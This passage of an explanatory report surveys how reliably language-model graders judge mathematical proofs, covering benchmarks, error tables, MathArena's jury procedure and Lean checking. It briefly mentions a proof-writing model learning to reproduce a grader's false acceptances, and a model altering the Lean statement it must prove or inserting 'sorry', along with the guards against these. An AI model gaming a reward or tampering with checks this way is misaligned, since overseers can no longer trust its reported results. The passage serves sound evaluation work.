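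Mathematicians marked each proof as correct, partial or having major issues. Across 137 proofs, the three graders' pooled verdicts matched the mathematicians' 66.2% of the time. Always giving the most common mark would have matched 39.4% of the time. The graders were too generous in 20.0% of verdicts and too harsh in 13.9%.

In 7.1% of all verdicts, a grader called a proof correct when the mathematicians had not. This figure understates how often the graders accepted a flawed proof, because the total includes verdicts on correct proofs. The mathematicians gave the most common of their three marks to 39.4% of the proofs, so they must have marked between 21% and 39% as correct. The graders therefore called between 9% and 12% of the flawed proofs correct.

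This is much lower than GPT-5.5's 27% on VerifierBench, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because graders here could mark a solution with a suspected gap as "partial", an option VerifierBench doesn't offer. The mathematicians also read summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before deciding, and used OpenAI's Codex to help check the solutions, so some of the agreement may come from mathematicians and graders relying on similar models.

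Sorani and colleagues also gave the graders a model-written summary of the proof with a list of its problems, a summary of the supporting code, and a comparison of the two. With this help, the graders called only 6% to 8% of the flawed proofs correct, but they were too harsh more often (18.0% of verdicts) and their overall agreement fell to 63.3%. The extra material mostly made them stricter, as the GIMO prompt did for older models.

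These results don't cover every strong new model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% on olympiad proofs in the LeanPRM study, and even at that level a single verdict is far from certain.

### The errors that slip through

Kong and colleagues classified the mistakes of two graders, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors.

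The next table shows which errors the two graders missed in the invalid proofs they accepted.

| Type of error missed | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 74 | 152 |
| Structure: incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy: proving the wrong thing or misreading the problem | 11 | 34 |
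| Assumptions: unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Reasoning errors make up about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's misses and 61% of Intern-S2's. This may be because they are the most common type in the test set. Kong and colleagues don't report how many errors of each type the set contains, so these shares don't show which type is hardest to detect. The mix of missed errors is similar for a strong and a weak grader, which suggests that it comes at least partly from the proofs themselves.

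A model can miss errors that it seldom makes itself. Only two of GPT-5.5's 94 incorrect proofs failed for structural reasons, but as a grader it overlooked 25 structural errors in other models' proofs.

### Does a good proof writer make a good grader?

Kong and colleagues compared proof writing and grading on the same mathematics, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both their writing and grading tests. They ranked eleven entries (ten models, with GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings) by how many of the problems each could prove, and compared this with how well each graded 91 proofs of the same problems. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

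| Grading measure | Rank correlation with proof writing |
|---|---|
| Rejecting invalid proofs, with credit for the explanation | 0.78 |
| Accepting valid proofs | −0.49 |
| Balanced F1, which combines the two | 0.21 |

Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, but they tended to reject more valid proofs too, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.5 proved 62% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, yet their balanced F1 scores were almost equal, at 58.0 and 58.5. GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid proofs, while Gemini accepted more than 99%.

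The correlation of 0.78 has two plausible explanations. A model that can solve a problem may know where the difficulty lies and check whether the proof deals with it. Alternatively, strong writers may apply a stricter standard, which would also explain why they reject more valid proofs. The data don't show which explanation is right. With only eleven entries, a correlation smaller than about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, so the other two figures are weak evidence of any relationship.

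In practice, a model's record at writing proofs is a poor guide to its value as a grader.

### Seven graders against university experts

*QEDBENCH*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers older models but has far more human marking than most such tests. Five models wrote proofs of 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, usually with two experts per proof and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

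The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives results for three of the graders. Its figures for valid proofs rejected by GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are derived from the other published rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% |

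DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections. DeepSeek-V3 looked better calibrated only because its extra false rejections offset more of its false acceptances. A grader can therefore match the experts' pass rate while disagreeing with them about which proofs should pass.

The graders' leniency also varied by subject. The largest average overmarking in any one subject was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick, both in combinatorics. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low, probably because they deducted marks for skipping routine steps in standard integrals, which experts accept.

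The quality of the proofs explains part of this pattern. A grader that gives nearly everything a high mark will overmark most where the proofs are worst. Combinatorics was among the weakest subjects for the models that wrote the proofs, with pass rates of 27.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In differential equations, such a grader has little room to overmark Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because all their proofs passed.

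*QEDBENCH* also tested whether formatting affected the graders. Marks from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated weakly, at about 0.16, with how densely a proof used the typesetting language LaTeX. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no correlation. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in marks, so LaTeX density can't explain much of the leniency.

Some of these graders took marks off solutions for pointing out that a statement was false, and this matters more as the models that write proofs become more candid. In the BrokenArXiv test, the MathArena team asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 edition. It called the statement false in 77 responses and admitted in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. A grader that rewards doing what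 the question asked would mark down the 77 responses that called the statement false, even though they were the best.

BrokenArXiv avoids this problem because its checker doesn't have to assess any mathematics. The organisers know that each statement is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the checker only has to classify the claim in each response. The checker agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

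### When valid proofs are rare

A grader can be fairly accurate even when every proof it accepts is invalid. Mahdavi and colleagues, who had hoped to automate the marking of their selection experiments with GPT-5, gave it 48 invalid USAMO proofs, 24 each for problems 5 and 6. It accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), but its precision was zero.

The paper includes one of the seven. Problem 5 asks for which exponents *k* the sum of the *k*th powers of the numbers in row *n* of Pascal's triangle is divisible by *n* + 1 for every *n*. The answer is every even *k*. In row 2, for example, the numbers are 1, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, which is divisible by 3, but the numbers themselves add up to 4, which isn't.

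The proof correctly rules out odd exponents. For even ones, it argues as follows:

1. The sum equals the number of tables of 0s and 1s with *n* rows, *k* columns and the same number of 1s in every column.
2. Take a polygon with *n* + 1 corners, put a star on one corner and place the rows of a table on the others, in order.
3. Turning the polygon never leaves it unchanged, because the star moves. The polygons therefore fall into groups of *n* + 1, and their total number is divisible by *n* + 1.
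4. Each table corresponds to exactly one polygon, so the number of tables is also divisible by *n* + 1.

Step 4 is false. The star can go on any of the *n* + 1 corners, so each table gives *n* + 1 different polygons. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 2, there are two tables but four polygons. The number of polygons is divisible by *n* + 1 however many tables there are, so nothing about the sum follows from step 3.

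A grader could also have noticed that the argument never uses the fact that *k* is even. If it were valid, it would also apply to *k* = 1, which contradicts the first half of the proof.

GPT-5's assessment included praise for a "clean combinatorial construction" and the remark that "the conclusion matches the ground truth". The second remark suggests that the correct final answer counted as support for the argument. One example can't establish a general habit, but this is the kind of mistake Mahdavi and colleagues described when they wrote that graders reward procedure over validity. The proof uses a respectable technique and takes its steps in the right order, but checking the smallest case would expose an error.

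GPT-5 accepted 15% of these invalid proofs. At that rate, even if a grader accepts every valid proof, about one in eight of the proofs it grades must be valid for half of its acceptances to be correct. On problems at the limit of a writer's ability, valid proofs are often much rarer.

### How MathArena combines models and people

For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues used model graders for the first marking and people for the final one. The procedure had five steps:

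1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. People then rewrote much of most schemes, partly because some drafts rejected small variations on valid approaches.
2. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics, so that layout would have less influence.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded the proof, and could run code to check calculations.
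4. If the three scores were close, the lowest became the jury's score. If not, each model read all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest of the new scores counted. The team recommends treating scores within one point as close, although a bug made the limit two points in the actual run.
5. People reviewed every solution, with the models' explanations to help them.

The team took the lowest score because, in its experience, model graders are too generous. The table gives the final scores of three proof writers as percentages of the available points. The other columns show how many points above or below the final score the jury's score and each individual grader's score were.

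| Proof writer | Final score after human review | Jury | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | −0.6 | +11.3 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | −0.6 | +19.1 | +11.9 | 0 |

The jury came within a point of the final score for all three writers. GPT-5.4 alone did just as well, so the jury's main advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which grader to trust. Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19 points too high and its own 11 points too high, so a preference for its own work can't be the main reason its scores are inflated.

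The close agreement probably overstates the jury's accuracy, since the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding. For two geometry problems with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant error, and they mainly checked that the penalties were consistent. They would also have missed any error in those proofs that all three models missed.

The wording of the marking schemes mattered more than the team expected. Small ambiguities often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. Anyone copying the procedure should therefore allow time to revise the schemes after a trial run.

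MathArena took stronger precautions for two undergraduate contests in late 2025, where the official juries marked the models' proofs. Graders at Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition didn't know that a model had written the submission. The Putnam graders knew they were marking models' proofs, but not which models had written them.

The platform has since retired its contest proofs. Its three current benchmarks use final answers, false claims and Lean proofs, and none requires anyone to judge whether a written proof is valid.

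### Proofs without a reference

A new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme, and graders do worse without them. On Trojan-Bench, the set of olympiad solutions with planted errors, the best of 14 models reached a kappa of only 0.53 without either, compared with 0.76 between the two human annotators. Ospanov and colleagues found that even with both, no model they tested with ordinary prompting reached 0.70, which some researchers treat as acceptable for automated marking in schools. Training doesn't easily make up for the missing materials. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic flawed solutions raised its kappa from 0.02 to 0.35 with a reference and scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them.

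Researchers have proposed several ways to check a proof when there is nothing to compare it with. Each replaces part of the judgement with something easier to verify.

**Consequence-based evaluation**, proposed in February 2026, tests whether a solution is useful. A model receives the candidate solution as a worked example and then tries related questions with known answers. A solution with a sound method should help more than a flawed one. This avoids judging the argument directly, but a solution can be useful without being a valid proof. The solution that guesses the sum of the first 100 odd numbers from three cases would also help a model find the sum of the first 200, because the pattern happens to be true. The evaluation also depends on finding related questions that need the same idea. It is better suited to ranking several candidates than to certifying one.

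**Pseudo-formalisation**, from May 2026, keeps the proof in ordinary language but has a model divide it into parts, each with its own premises and conclusion. A grader then checks each part separately. This can expose unstated assumptions. In the flawed USAMO proof, for example, the claim that each table gives one polygon would become a separate statement that a grader could test on a small case. Anyone relying on the verdict must still trust that the rewritten version matches the original and that the grader judges each part correctly. If the model silently repaired a gap while rewriting, the grader would accept an invalid proof.

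Running code can support a claim without proving it. For instance, code can check the formulas in the Ramanujan Challenge to many decimal places. But the code needs checking too, and models do this badly by default. On the challenge's supporting code and Lean files, the three new graders agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time, the same as if they had always given the most common mark. When they also received reports from running the code, and summaries of the code and the proof, agreement rose to 63.3% and wrongly favourable verdicts fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of all verdicts.

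Formal checking in Lean gives the strongest guarantee, because Lean checks every step of the formal proof. According to Sorani and colleagues, a person must still inspect the formal statement of the problem, the definitions it uses and any axioms the proof adds. Their scripts also search for commands such as "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

Errors in the statement or definitions can be subtle. In Lean, 2 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers have the type "natural number", so a formula copied from paper can change meaning. MathArena uses the Comparator tool to stop a model from altering the statement it has to prove, but a person experienced in Lean still checks that the statement matches the original claim.

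A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument beside it is correct. The two may use different reasoning, and the written argument may contain errors that the formal proof avoids. This matters to a journal, a teacher or a team rewarding a model for its written proofs, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

The main limit is coverage. Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% on MathArena's research statements only because a reviewer had removed those too hard to formalise. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score near zero without that screening.

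### Choosing a check for the purpose

How much checking a verdict needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. One invalid proof in a large training set does little harm, but an invalid proof of a new theorem may mislead everyone who builds on it.

A useful spot check can be small. If an expert reads 59 accepted proofs, chosen at random, and finds all of them valid, the share of invalid proofs among all accepted proofs is below 5% with 95% confidence. Requiring several different models to agree before the expert check is an inexpensive way to reduce false acceptances. Grayzel found the same trade-off between unanimous and majority votes on ProofBench as on IMO-GradingBench.

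| Purpose | Error that matters most | Check required | When to bring in an expert or Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Overmarking one model's proofs more than another's | Grade with models from several companies, hide the writers' names and compare each writer's average with human marks | Experts should mark the proofs whenever the gap between two models is no larger than the graders' error |
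| Filtering training data | False acceptances, and false rejections that remove unusual but valid approaches | Require different graders to agree, then measure precision on the filtered set | An expert should read a random sample of accepted proofs from every source, and some of the rejected ones |
| Rewarding a proof writer | False acceptances that the writer can learn to produce again | Track an outside grader's scores during training and test the reward grader on the writer's newest proofs | Experts should mark proofs blind at intervals, and at once if the reward rises while the outside scores don't. Lean can supply the reward directly if the writer produces formal proofs |
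| Certifying a new theorem | Any false acceptance | Use model graders to find possible errors, never as the final approval | Always. Either experts check the whole argument, or Lean checks a formal proof and a person confirms its statement, definitions and axioms |
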